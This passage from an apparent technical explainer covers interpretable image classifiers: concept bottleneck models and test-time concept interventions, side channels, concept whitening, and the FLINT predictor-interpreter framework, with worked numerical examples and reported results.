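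where σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the target and in the concepts. With 10 concepts, 1,000 inputs, target noise of 1 and concept noise of 0.1, the bound is 0.11/1.1, so the bottleneck has at most a tenth of the excess error. If the two noise levels change places, the bound rises to 0.91 and the guaranteed advantage nearly vanishes. Real image classifiers are not linear, but the formula suggests that a bottleneck pays off when the concepts are few and easier to measure than the target.

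Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that a single wrong concept raised the error in predicting bird species by 25%. With 112 concepts and a concept error rate of 3%, an average bird has three or four wrong concept values.

### Linear probes on ordinary networks and on SENN

The linear probes predicted concepts less accurately than the bottleneck models on both x-rays and birds. The researchers rescaled each x-ray concept to a standard deviation of 1, so always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. The bottleneck models had an error of about 0.53, and the best linear probe on the standard network had an error of 0.68. Most bird attributes are absent from most species, which makes a low error rate easy to reach, so the F1 score is a better measure for birds. It was 0.92 for the bottleneck models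 and 0.77 for the probe.

Linear probes on SENN's concept layer again had an error of 0.68, even though SENN's designers meant its concepts to be interpretable. Koh and colleagues trained this SENN on the x-rays with ten concepts, replacing its small networks with ResNet-18s. They could not run SENN on CUB because it needed too much memory.

So SENN's penalties made the radiologists' concepts no easier for probes to predict than ordinary training did. SENN may have learned other useful properties of knees, which this test would miss. The probes also had only ten numbers from SENN as input, far fewer than the best layer of the standard network provides. But a hospital that wants a model to report bone spurs can't rely on SENN to learn that concept on its own.

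### TravelingBirds: a change of background

A classifier can learn to recognise a species by its usual surroundings. To test for this, Koh and colleagues built TravelingBirds from CUB. They cut every bird out of its photograph and pasted it onto a scene, with one randomly chosen type of scene for each species. They reshuffled the pairing in the test images, so a species seen only on forest paths during training might appear in coffee shops.

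The standard network got 62.7% of the test birds wrong. The joint and independent bottleneck models got 48.2% wrong and the sequential model 49.6%. The bottleneck models probably did better because many species share an attribute such as "black wing", so during training the attribute appears against many backgrounds, while each species appears against only one.

Even so, the bottleneck models' species error was at least twice that on ordinary photographs, and their concept error roughly doubled to 7%. Koh and colleagues caution that an arbitrary set of concepts would not necessarily improve robustness. Q-SENN's results with changed backgrounds showed that models can also gain robustness without concept labels.

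### Intervention on one bird

An intervention replaces a predicted concept value, and the model then recomputes the class. Suppose an independently trained model receives a poorly lit photograph of a male Red-winged Blackbird. This example uses invented numbers and three concepts instead of 112.

| Concept | Predicted value | Corrected value | Weight for Red-winged Blackbird | Weight for Rusty Blackbird |
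|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black belly | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| Red on wing | 0.2 | 1 | 4 | −2 |
| Brown on wing | 0.7 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

1. The network g produces the predicted values.
2. The linear layer f computes a score of 0.9 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 1.0 for the Red-winged Blackbird and 0.9 − 0.4 + 1.4 = 1.9 for the Rusty Blackbird, so the model gives the wrong answer.
3. The user looks at the wing, sees red and no brown, and enters 1 and 0.
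4. The layer f runs again, without g. The scores are now 4.9 and −1.1, and the answer is right.

The user needs to recognise a wing colour but not the species. The user can answer hypothetical questions in the same way, such as the radiologist's question about the bone spur. The answer describes the model, not the disease. If a model uses swelling as a sign of arthritis, correcting its swelling value can improve the prediction even if swelling doesn't cause arthritis.

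Models that take concept logits as input need an extra step, because no logit corresponds to "true". Koh and colleagues replace the concept's logit with the 95th percentile of its values on the training images if the concept is present, or the 5th percentile if it is absent.

### What simulated corrections achieved

To measure the benefit, Koh and colleagues simulated the expert with a program that replaced predicted concepts with the test image's annotations. For x-rays, the program corrected concepts in a fixed order, starting with the one whose correction had helped most on held-out images. Correcting two of the ten concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

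The independent model did best when all ten concepts were corrected, although it was slightly worse than the others without corrections. Its f was trained on annotated concept values, which are what corrections supply. In the other two training schemes, f was trained on predicted values, so corrected values differ from the inputs it was trained on.

A joint model with λ = 0.01 on the x-rays got slightly worse when the program corrected its concepts. The weak concept loss had let its units stop matching the concepts they were named after, and f had learned to use whatever they represented instead. A linear f also gained less from corrections than the three-layer one, although their accuracy beforehand was similar, and the researchers could not explain why. A buyer therefore cannot tell from a model's accuracy on classes and concepts how well it will respond to correction.

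For birds, the program corrected whole groups of attributes, such as all wing colours, in random order. Correcting several groups substantially improved the independent and sequential models, but not the joint model, which was the most accurate without corrections. When the researchers connected f to probabilities instead of logits, corrections improved the joint model too, but its error without corrections rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

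### Why the simulated expert is optimistic

The program never makes a mistake, and on CUB its answers contain more information than a person could see, because they are the majority-vote labels and each one directly narrows down the species. Shin and colleagues found that correcting all the concepts reduced the CUB error to zero, whereas the classifiers that Saralajew and colleagues gave the original annotations misclassified most birds. On SkinCon, a set of skin photographs with concepts from dermatologists, an error of about 29% remained after all the concepts were corrected.

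Majority voting can also make a truthful correction harmful. Most Black Terns in CUB have black underparts, but some have white ones. Shin and colleagues show that a model trained on the majority-voted labels may recognise a tern with white underparts only if someone enters "black" as their colour.

Hidden body parts also cause problems for intervention. In the original bird experiments, the program entered 0 for every attribute of a part that the photograph didn't show. Shin and colleagues applied this rule to birds for which the model had predicted every concept correctly, so intervention should have changed nothing. Instead, the error grew to more than seven times its starting value, because the rule treated hidden attributes as absent.

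Real annotators are also often unsure. *Human Uncertainty in Concept-Based AI Systems* (2023) introduces CUB-S, a relabelling of CUB in which people state how confident they are in each attribute. It reports that training on uncertain labels may help a model handle uncertain corrections.

### Choosing which concepts to correct

Nobody will check 112 attributes for each photograph, so much of the later work asks which ones a user should check first. Shin and colleagues compared several ways of scoring concepts. The simplest useful one picks the concept with the most uncertain prediction, meaning the probability closest to 0.5. Another considers how much the class prediction would move:

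score of concept i = (1 − ĉᵢ) × D(ŷ if ĉᵢ = 0, ŷ) + ĉᵢ × D(ŷ if ĉᵢ = 1, ŷ)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one set of class probabilities differs from another. The formula weights each of the two possible answers by its predicted probability. For 112 concepts, it requires 226 runs of f per image, which take little compute because f is small.

On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts came first. The gap was smaller when whole groups of concepts were corrected together, with 11 of the 28 groups needed in random order and 7 with the most uncertain first. On SkinCon, ordering concepts by the expected change in the predicted class worked best, though by a smaller margin, and corrections made the sequential and joint models worse in any order. Dividing a fixed total of corrections across a batch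 so that difficult images received more worked better than giving each image the same number.

Other strategies consider the effort each question requires or the answers already given. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) scores the effort needed to label each concept and chooses the next question for an already trained model. This suits medicine, where one concept may need only a glance and another a laboratory test. *Learning to Receive Help* (2023) distinguishes static policies, which ask about concepts in the same order for every image, from dynamic ones, which choose each question based on the answers so far. *Learning to Intervene on Concept Bottlenecks* (2023) adds a memory of past mistakes, so that a correction on one image can also be applied to similar new images. Some models, including the one in *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), represent dependencies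 between concepts, so that users don't have to correct related concepts one by one.

Shen, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models*, replace f with a small set of decision trees trained to imitate it. The trees treat each concept as on or off, and each path through a tree uses a combination of at most three concepts. The user checks the combinations whose paths contribute most unevenly to the different classes. On CUB, the trees were initially less accurate than the linear layer (75.9% against 79.8%), but overtook it once the user had checked three combinations. On TravelingBirds, they needed seven combinations to reach the accuracy that the linear layer reached with 30.

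*Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) orders the concepts by usefulness and trains nested class predictors, each using more concepts than the last. With 16 corrected concepts on CUB, the predictor that uses only those 16 reached 88.7% accuracy, while the one that uses all 112 reached 83.0%. With 32 corrected concepts, the accuracies were 98.5% and 91.9%. The full predictor has to combine corrected values of exactly 0 or 1 with uncorrected values in between, a mixture unlike its training data. The accuracies are also high in large part because the expert who corrects the concepts never makes a mistake.

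### Imperfect experts and missing concepts

*Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) uses an artificial task to test models under less favourable conditions. The models sort pictures of fictional robots into two types, defined by a rule that the researchers control and that depends on the shapes of the robots' body parts. An ordinary network reached 88% accuracy. A bottleneck model with the right concepts reached 84.5% alone and 92.0% after a perfect expert corrected all its uncertain concepts.

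With an expert who is right 80% of the time, the same model reached 88.6% when the expert could correct at most one concept, but 86.0% when the expert could correct all of them. The first correction goes to the concept most likely to change the answer. With further corrections, the expert's mistakes outweigh the benefit.

The benefit of corrections also depends on which concepts the expert gets wrong. Corrections from a language model that answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly gave 11% of the benefit of perfect corrections, compared with 42% for the simulated expert of the same accuracy. The language model's errors were mostly about whether the robot had knees, which the concept detector also could not detect.

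Correcting a model's concepts cannot add one that the designers left out. In another version of the task, the concept list included six kinds of foot, but 40% of the test robots had one of four others. Even with every listed concept correct, the bottleneck model classified only 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest. Its overall accuracy was still about two percentage points below the ordinary network's.

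### Corrections by real people

Few studies so far have tested concept bottleneck models with people. The largest, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), had 705 participants across two tasks. In one task, 342 people had to tell Le Conte's Sparrows from Savannah Sparrows with the help of a six-concept model that was right on 80% of the pictures. The researchers chose photographs that showed all six features and checked the labels by hand, which removed the problem of voted labels.

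People working alone were right 73% of the time. Those who saw only the model's answer reached 79%, those who also saw its concepts 82%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. Only the last two groups did significantly better than people working alone, and the differences among the three assisted groups were not significant.

Participants mostly used corrections as intended, changing 33% of the wrong concept values and 5% of the right ones. But 30 of the 86 people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raised the group's accuracy to 86%, significantly above the 79% for people who saw only the answer. The groups are then no longer randomised, however, and people who correct a model may also look harder at the birds. Bogani and colleagues reply that excluding inactive participants made no difference in their second task, sorting fraudulent emails from legitimate ones. But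 the concepts in that task, such as "time pressure", were matters of judgement, and correcting them did not improve accuracy.

People also change concepts to try out adjustments, not only to fix errors. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts did each almost equally often, and made fewer changes as they got used to the model. Tests that count only corrected errors don't measure these trial adjustments.

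### Why a side channel spoils intervention

An obvious remedy for missing concepts is to give f a second input computed directly from the image:

ŷ = f(ĉ, z(x))

The extra input z(x) is a side channel. It can carry information that the concepts leave out, but it can also duplicate information they contain. Suppose that in the blackbird example a side channel has picked up the same evidence of a brown wing from the pixels and adds 7 to the Rusty Blackbird's score. After the user's correction, that species scores −1.1 + 7 = 5.9 and the Red-winged Blackbird scores 4.9, so the answer stays wrong because f still uses the uncorrected information in the side channel. Koh and colleagues noted this problem in 2020 and suggested penalising the side channel for using existing concepts.

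The robot task shows the trade-off. Concept embedding models, a popular design, compute two lists of numbers from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and blend them according to the concept's predicted value. These lists act as a side channel. When the labelled concepts omitted some kinds of foot, the embedding model started at 85.8% and the plain bottleneck at 77.6%, but perfect corrections raised the embedding model by about 2 points and the plain bottleneck by 8. When the labelled concepts were complete, the two models started level, and the plain bottleneck was almost 3 points ahead after corrections.

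Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model relies on its side channel. They run the model twice on each image, once normally and once with a side-channel input that does not depend on the image, and report the share of images for which the two predictions agree. Their definition of a side channel also covers weights computed from the image, which would include SENN's.

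Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on adding two handwritten digits, a task where the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra added a penalty for disagreement between the two runs. The penalised models depended more on their concepts and responded better to corrections. In a model that judges from a photograph whether a face is young, the penalty lowered accuracy only from 84.94% to 84.75% and moved most of the large weights from unnamed side-channel units to concepts such as grey hair.

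When f is linear, the penalty cannot always remove the need for the side channel. If the class depends on exactly one of two concepts being present, no weighted sum of the two can express that, so the side channel has to supply the combination. A more flexible f can compute it from the concepts themselves, but is harder to read than a linear one.

### Concept whitening: labelled concepts without a bottleneck

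*Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) describes a module that replaces a normalisation layer, a standard component that rescales hidden values, in an ordinary network. The module assigns some of the layer's axes to labelled concepts and leaves the others free. Later layers use all the axes, so the class prediction isn't limited to information from the labelled concepts.

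The module first whitens the hidden values z, which means shifting and mixing them so that each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1 and no two are correlated. It then rotates the result:

z′ = QᵀW(z − μ)

Here μ is the average of z, and W is a matrix that satisfies WᵀW = Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden values. Q is a rotation, so QQᵀ is the identity matrix and

(QᵀW)ᵀ(QᵀW) = WᵀQQᵀW = WᵀW

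The values stay whitened under any rotation. Whitening therefore narrows the invertible mixings available to an ordinary network to rotations, and the training procedure uses the labelled images to choose one. It looks for the rotation Q that maximises the average value of airplane images on the "airplane" axis, of bed images on the "bed" axis, and so on. It updates Q once every 20 batches and trains the rest of the network for classification in between.

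The concept images can come from a separate collection, so the main dataset needs no concept labels. Chen and colleagues classified scenes from Places365, using objects cropped from MS COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, as concept images. They started from pretrained networks and needed one extra pass through the data. Accuracy changed by less than a percentage point in all four networks they tried, from 54.5% to 53.9% for a ResNet-18 and from 54.7% to 54.9% for a ResNet-50. A small change is to be expected, because each run assigned concepts to only three axes and left the others free to encode other information.

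The separation between concepts improved much more. Chen and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the hidden values of images showing different concepts, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity averaged 0.74 in an ordinary ResNet-18 and 0.05 with whitening. It was also 0.74 in a network with an added loss that trained one unit to recognise each concept, much as a bottleneck does. Units can therefore predict their concepts well even when images of different concepts have similar values across the whole layer.

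How well an axis matches its name depends on the layer it is in. When the researchers put the module in the second layer, the images with the highest "airplane" values mostly showed white or grey objects on a blue background. When they put it in the sixteenth layer, those images showed airplanes. The network could not yet represent airplanes in the second layer, so labels alone did not tie the axis to the concept there.

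To find out whether the network uses a concept, Chen and colleagues shuffle the values on its axis among the test images and divide the new loss by the old one. A ratio near 1 means the concept contributes nothing. The airplane axis mattered for recognising airfields but not bedrooms. This test checks faithfulness one axis at a time, but it cannot show that the named axes account for the prediction. Most of the information may lie on the unnamed ones. Editing the "bed" value would also run into the side-channel problem, because whitening removes only linear relationships between axes, and an unnamed axis can still carry information about beds in a nonlinear form.

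Whitening also assumes that concepts can be uncorrelated, but many are not. Airplanes and sky, for example, tend to appear together, so a layer that decorrelates their axes has to distort at least one of them. Chen and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement by giving related concepts a shared group of axes, which may correlate with one another but not with axes in other groups.

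## FLINT: a classifier and its interpreter trained together

SENN and concept bottleneck models both compute the class from the concepts, so a poor set of concepts lowers accuracy. FLINT (Framework to Learn with Interpretation) avoids this by using one network, the predictor, to classify images and another, the interpreter, to explain the predictions. The predictor keeps its accuracy, but most doubts about FLINT arise because the explanation and the decision come from different networks.

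### Prediction and interpretation as separate tasks

Parekh and colleagues treat predicting a class and describing what in the image led to the prediction as two related but distinct tasks. People judge the two by different standards, and a kind of model that suits one may not suit the other. They call the joint problem supervised learning with interpretation. For a training set S, the aim is to find a predictor f and an interpreter g that

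minimise L_pred(f, S) + L_int(f, g, S)

where L_pred measures f's classification errors and L_int measures how poorly g interprets f. The interpreter has to come from a family of models that depends on f. An interpreter that saw only f's answers could account for them with properties that f never computed.

In SENN, a single function has to do well on both terms. In FLINT, f is a deep network with no structural restrictions, and only g has a readable form. Training still restricts f a little, because f and g share hidden layers whose weights are adjusted by both losses.

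### How the interpreter reads the predictor

The designers first choose one or more late hidden layers of f. Let f_I(x) be the values of those layers for an image x, joined into one list. A small network Ψ, about three layers deep, turns this list into J non-negative numbers:

Φ(x) = (φ₁(x), …, φ_J(x)) = Ψ(f_I(x))

Each φⱼ is an attribute function, and its value is the activation of one learned concept. A linear classifier then computes class probabilities from the J activations:

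g(x) = softmax(WᵀΦ(x))

The softmax function exponentiates each class score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials, so the results add up to 1. Unlike SENN's weights, the weights W are the same for every image, so g's output depends on the image only through the J activations.

Parekh and colleagues tested FLINT mainly on four datasets with ten classes each: MNIST, FashionMNIST (small grey pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 and a subset of QuickDraw (hand-drawn sketches). For MNIST and FashionMNIST, f was a small convolutional network, and g computed 25 attributes from its last convolutional layer. For CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, f was a ResNet-18, and g used two of its later layers to compute 36 attributes for CIFAR-10 and 24 for QuickDraw. The ResNet predictor has 11 million parameters, and the interpreter adds about 530,000.

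### The losses

The interpretation loss has three parts, with weights β, γ and δ that the designers choose:

L_int = β L_of + γ L_if + δ L_cd

The first part, L_of, is for fidelity to output, meaning that g should give the same class as f:

L_of = −Σ g(x)ᵀ log f(x)

The true labels appear only in L_pred, so g learns to reproduce f's mistakes as well as its correct predictions. Because of the order of the two networks in the formula, the loss also favors a high probability from g for f's top class, even where f is uncertain. For example, if f gives one class a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, the loss is 0.61 when g gives the same probabilities, but falls to 0.36 when g gives the first class a probability of 1.

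The second part, L_if, is for fidelity to input. As in SENN, a decoder d rebuilds the image from the concept values, and the loss is the squared difference from the original:

L_if = Σ (d(Φ(x)) − x)²

Without this term, the attributes would only need to retain whatever g uses to match f's answer.

The third part, L_cd, is for conciseness and diversity. SENN encourages both through sparsity, but Parekh and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how evenly a quantity is spread over a list. They first turn a list of activations v into proportions with the softmax function, and then compute the entropy E of those proportions:

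pᵢ = exp(vᵢ) / (exp(v₁) + … + exp(v_J))

E(v) = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p_J log p_J)

If all activations are equal, the entropy takes its maximum value, log J. If one activation far exceeds the rest, the entropy is close to zero. The loss is

L_cd = −E(Φ̄) + Σ E(Φ(x)) + η Σ ‖Φ(x)‖₁

where Φ̄ is the average of the activations over a batch of training images and ‖Φ(x)‖₁ is the sum of one image's activations. Training minimises the entropy of each image and, because of the minus sign, maximises the entropy of the batch average.

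The following example, with invented numbers, shows why the two signs differ. Three images have these activations for three attributes:

| Image | Attribute 1 | Attribute 2 | Attribute 3 | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| B | 0 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Average of the three | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 1.10 |

For image A, the proportions are 0.74, 0.16 and 0.10, which give an entropy of 0.75 out of a maximum of 1.10. If training minimised only the entropy of each image, it could activate only attribute 1 for every image. The average proportions across the batch would then also have an entropy of 0.75. In the table, each image relies mostly on one attribute, but the batch uses all three equally, so the average has the maximum entropy.

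The remaining term, the L1 penalty, discourages large activations, because entropy alone doesn't limit their size. Doubling the activations of image A to 4, 1 and 0 lowers its entropy from 0.75 to 0.27, although the same attributes are active in the same ratio, and g can cancel the change by halving its weights. Without the penalty, training could therefore keep reducing the entropy by inflating the activations. Parekh and colleagues report that this often led to poor optimisation.

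The researchers also want diversity to keep attributes from merely copying the classes, but the entropy terms only partly ensure this. With ten classes and ten attributes, giving each class its own attribute produces very low entropy for each image and the highest possible entropy for a balanced batch. With 25 attributes, the same solution would leave 15 unused and keep the batch entropy below its maximum, which discourages it somewhat. Attributes still copied classes when β was too high or when g took its input from the last block of the ResNet. The researchers avoided this by lowering β and using earlier layers.

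### Relevance scores

To explain a prediction, FLINT multiplies each activation by its weight for the predicted class and divides by the largest such product in absolute value:

relevance of attribute j = φⱼ(x)wⱼ / maxᵢ |φᵢ(x)wᵢ|

Suppose the weights for image A's predicted class are 1.5, −1 and 0.3.

| Attribute | Activation | Weight | Contribution | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
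| 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |

The local interpretation of an image is the set of attributes whose relevance exceeds a chosen threshold. With a threshold of 0.2, the interpretation in this example contains only attribute 1. For a global interpretation, Parekh and colleagues average each attribute's relevance over the training images that f assigns to a class, then list the class-attribute pairs whose average exceeds the threshold. SENN has no comparable global interpretation because its weights change from image to image.

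The relevance score covers only the predicted class, which can be misleading. Suppose a runner-up class has weights of 1.4, −2 and 0. Its score is 2.8 − 1 = 1.8, compared with 2.5 for the predicted class. Attribute 1 accounts for only 0.2 of the 0.7-point lead, because it supports both classes almost equally. Attribute 2 accounts for the other 0.5, but the explanation leaves it out. A birdwatcher who wants to know why the model chose one species over another would need to compare the attributes' contributions to both classes, which could be calculated from the same activations and weights.

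### Training in stages

Applying all the losses from the beginning often led to very poor results, so FLINT adds them in stages. It uses only the classification and reconstruction losses for the first two epochs (passes through the training data). It adds the fidelity-to-output loss in the third epoch, when f's outputs are already reasonable targets for g, and the conciseness and diversity loss in the fourth.

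The exact timing of the later losses hardly matters unless they start very late. Parekh and colleagues tried different starting points on CIFAR-10, with 25 epochs of training in total. Fidelity stayed between 92% and 94% as long as the fidelity loss began by epoch 14. When it began at epoch 24, fidelity dropped to 86.3%, and an average explanation needed 4.5 attributes instead of 2.6.

The second network adds little training time when f is deep. On CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, training FLINT took about 10% longer than training the predictor alone, though on MNIST, where f is small, it took about twice as long. SENN was much slower because of its stability penalty. For the same number of epochs on the same graphics processor, SENN took 2,311 seconds on MNIST, compared with 518 for FLINT, and 10,548 seconds on QuickDraw, compared with 1,207 for FLINT. The QuickDraw models had different backbones,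 so not all of that gap is due to the penalty.

### Finding out what an attribute stands for

FLINT's losses do not tie its attributes to named concepts. To interpret an attribute, Parekh and colleagues begin, as SENN's designers did, with the training images that activate it most strongly, taking three from each relevant class. These images often leave the concept unclear. For example, one CIFAR-10 attribute responded most to white dogs, so it could represent the colour, the face or the whole animal.

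They therefore add a second step called activation maximisation with partial initialisation. It starts from a darkened copy of one of the three images, with pixel values reduced to 30% or 40% of the original. An optimiser then changes the pixels over 300 steps to

maximise λ_φ φⱼ(x) − λ_tv TV(x) − λ_bo Bo(x)

The first term raises the activation of attribute j. TV(x) measures differences between neighbouring pixels, so subtracting it keeps the picture smooth. The last term keeps pixel values within a normal range. The faint original gives the optimiser something to enhance. For the white dogs, the resulting pictures emphasised the area around the eyes and nose.

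The pictures are most useful for attributes that several classes share. A FashionMNIST attribute relevant to pullovers, coats and shirts responded to long sleeves. A QuickDraw attribute relevant to dogs and lions responded to similar curved strokes, which form the dogs' ears and mouths and the lions' manes. People would be unlikely to choose these strokes as a concept, although the two kinds of drawing do share them.

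A name can also describe an attribute less accurately than it first appears to. The researchers call one CUB attribute "red-headed birds". Its relevant species include the Red-headed Woodpecker and the Purple Finch, but also the Scarlet Tanager and Summer Tanager, whose males are red over most of the body, and the Common Tern, which has a black cap and a red bill. "Red on or near the head" would cover them all, but so might several other descriptions.

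As another check, the researchers set one attribute to zero, rebuild the image with the decoder, and compare the result with the normal reconstruction. Two attributes for QuickDraw cats looked nearly the same in the optimised pictures, but this comparison suggested that one tracked the left ear and the other the right. A third attribute responded mainly to blotchy textures but also gave the decoder information about whether the head was on the right side of the drawing, which the label "blotchy texture" would leave out.

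### A survey with false descriptions

To test whether other people see the same concepts, Parekh and colleagues surveyed 20 people about ten QuickDraw attributes. For each attribute, participants saw the three strongest images from every relevant class, the optimised pictures and a written description. They then said whether the description fitted the patterns in the optimised pictures. Four of the ten descriptions were deliberately false. Each false description named a part of the animal or object that the pictures did not emphasise, which made it harder to spot than random text.

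| Description | Agreed | Disagreed | Didn't know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 77.5% | 12.5% | 10.0% |
| False | 8.8% | 83.7% | 7.5% |

The responses to the false descriptions show that participants weren't agreeing with whatever they read. This makes the survey a better test than SENN's, which relied on the researchers' own reading of the images. But FLINT's users have to come up with descriptions themselves, which is harder than recognising a suitable one. The researchers also chose the attributes, and at least 16 of the participants had a master's degree or higher in a field close to computer science, electrical engineering or statistics. The survey did not include SENN's concepts, so it can't show that FLINT's are easier to understand.

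### Accuracy and agreement

The table gives the accuracy for an ordinary network trained only to classify, for both FLINT networks, and for SENN. The last column gives fidelity to output, the share of test images on which g and f choose the same class.

| Dataset | Ordinary network | FLINT's predictor f | FLINT's interpreter g | SENN | Fidelity of g to f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.9% | 98.9% | 98.3% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
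| FashionMNIST | 90.4% | 90.5% | 86.8% | 84.2% | 91.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 84.7% | 84.5% | 84.0% | 77.8% | 93.2% |
| QuickDraw | 85.3% | 85.7% | 85.4% | 85.5% | 90.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 70.7% | 70.8% | 69.9% | – | 85.2% |
| CUB (2011 version) | 71.3% | 71.0% | 68.7% | – | 80.0% |

The first four rows are averages over four runs, and the last two rows are each from a single run. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. FLINT used 72 attributes for CIFAR-100. For CUB, it used 180 attributes and a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet.

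Training f together with g caused almost no loss of accuracy on any dataset. The comparison between f and the ordinary network is fair because they have the same architecture, even though later models such as Q-SENN did much better on CUB with larger networks. The comparison with SENN is weaker because SENN used a different backbone from FLINT on CIFAR-10 and QuickDraw, and De Santis and colleagues later found that a better backbone removed much of SENN's deficit on CUB.

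Parekh and colleagues also compared g's fidelity with that of two post-hoc methods, LIME and VIBI, which approximate a classifier without access to its hidden layers. On CIFAR-10, LIME matched f on 31.5% of images and VIBI on 65.5%. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because g uses the hidden layers from which f computes its answer.

FLINT's explanations were much shorter than SENN's, with fewer attributes at every threshold. At low thresholds, most of SENN's concepts counted as relevant, even though its L1 penalty was 2.56 times as strong as FLINT's. On QuickDraw, adding the entropy terms to the L1 penalty shortened FLINT's explanations by close to one attribute, usually with a small loss of fidelity.

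But short explanations can also be a warning sign. On MNIST, only 14 of the 250 digit-attribute pairs had an average relevance above 0.2, or about 1.4 attributes per digit. That is close to having one detector for each digit, which would explain nothing.

### The shuffling test

Parekh and colleagues tested how much the outputs of SENN and g depend on the concept values. They shuffled the values among each image's concepts, so that the value for "long sleeves" might go to another concept, and measured how many percentage points of accuracy each model lost.

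| Model | MNIST | FashionMNIST | CIFAR-10 | QuickDraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLINT's interpreter g | 87.6 | 76.6 | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| SENN | 0.5 | 10.9 | 17.5 | 0.3 |

In all four cases, g's accuracy fell to about 10%, the level of random guessing among ten classes. SENN's accuracy hardly changed on MNIST and QuickDraw, which is some of the clearest evidence for the objection that its weights can determine the class by themselves. A SENN explanation might attribute a prediction of "7" to the diagonal stroke, even though the model would still answer "7" if that stroke's value were moved to another concept.

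Shuffling has little effect when an image's concept values are all similar, and a SENN that depended only on their total, not on which concept had which value, would also be unaffected. g's collapse is unsurprising because its weights are fixed and the attributes are its only input. The result confirms that g uses its attributes, but it gives no information about f, whose last layers never receive them.

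### What the ablations showed

Parekh and colleagues removed or varied parts of FLINT to see what each contributed. Without the decoder, the explanations were still concise, but for most attributes, neither the images that activated them most strongly nor the optimised images showed a consistent pattern. With the decoder, only a few attributes had this problem. They judged this by eye, and claim only that reconstruction makes an attribute's pattern more consistent, not that it makes the attribute meaningful.

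The choice of hidden layer had a large effect on fidelity. These are the results for QuickDraw when g read a single layer of the ResNet-18:

| Layer read by g | Accuracy of f | Fidelity of g to f | Attributes per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9th convolutional layer | 85.2% | 78.0% | 1.9 |
| 13th | 85.6% | 85.6% | 1.9 |
| 16th | 86.5% | 96.0% | 1.6 |

g can match f's predictions more easily when it reads layers closer to f's output, because f has already done more of the processing. If g read f's class scores, it could use one attribute per class and reach perfect fidelity with very short explanations, but these wouldn't show what f detected in the image. High fidelity and conciseness are therefore good signs only if the attributes aren't copies of the classes. Parekh and colleagues recommend starting with a late layer and moving to an earlier one if the reconstruction loss stays high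 and the entropy becomes extremely low.

The choice of J, the number of attributes, is also a compromise, because a larger J raises fidelity but gives the user more attributes to examine. On QuickDraw, fidelity was 19.5% with four attributes, 57.6% with eight and 90.8% with 24. MNIST is easier, and four attributes were enough for 87.4%, but each was then used for many digits, and the optimised pictures mixed several patterns. The researchers suggest choosing the smallest J beyond which fidelity hardly improves.

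### When predictor and interpreter disagree

FLINT defines an explanation only for images that the interpreter g and the classifier f assign to the same class. On CUB, they disagree on a fifth of the test images, or about 1,160 photographs. For those images, g's attributes support a species that f did not choose.

The accuracies of f and g differ by only 2.3 points on CUB, so in many of these cases either g is right and f is wrong, or both are wrong in different ways.

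Parekh and colleagues argue that some disagreement is tolerable if g ranks f's class near the top, since the attributes may still help explain f's choice. f's class was among g's top five for 96.7% of CUB images and among its top three for 96.9% of QuickDraw images. This standard is considerably weaker than the original requirement. An explanation of why an image might be a crow is of limited use when g ranks raven higher.

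The worst cases are those in which f is right and its class is not even in g's top three. There were 141 of these among the 20,000 QuickDraw test drawings, including three "apples" that look nothing like apples. To check that impression, the researchers calculated the projection depth of each drawing x relative to the 8,000 apples in the training set:

depth = 1 / (1 + largest value of |p·x − median| / spread)

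The calculation finds the direction p, out of all directions, in which x lies farthest from the median of the training apples, relative to their usual spread. A drawing that is extreme in any direction gets a low depth. All three apples had low depth, so they were outliers compared with the training apples, and they also look unusual. The predictor had still learned to classify them, in a way that the attributes do not capture. Users would most want an explanation for drawings like these.

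The researchers suggest using disagreement between the two networks as a warning about f's prediction, and the published accuracies on CUB support this. At most one network is right when they disagree, so the accuracies imply that f is right on at most 56% of the images where they disagree and on at least 75% of those where they agree. But the same arithmetic works for any two classifiers with similar accuracy, so the warning doesn't depend on FLINT's attributes, and training a second ordinary network would provide a similar one.

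### Agreement for different reasons

The images on which f and g agree pose a harder problem, because two networks can reach the same answer from different evidence. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects in general to using a second model to explain the first. If the explanation model agrees with the original 90% of the time, its explanations are wrong 10% of the time, and users can't tell which ones to trust. Even a model that agrees almost perfectly can give a false account of the evidence the original used. In Rudin's example, a model predicts reoffending from age and criminal history. Both correlate with race in the available data, so an explanation model could reproduce most of the predictions from race, and a judge would wrongly conclude that the original model used it.

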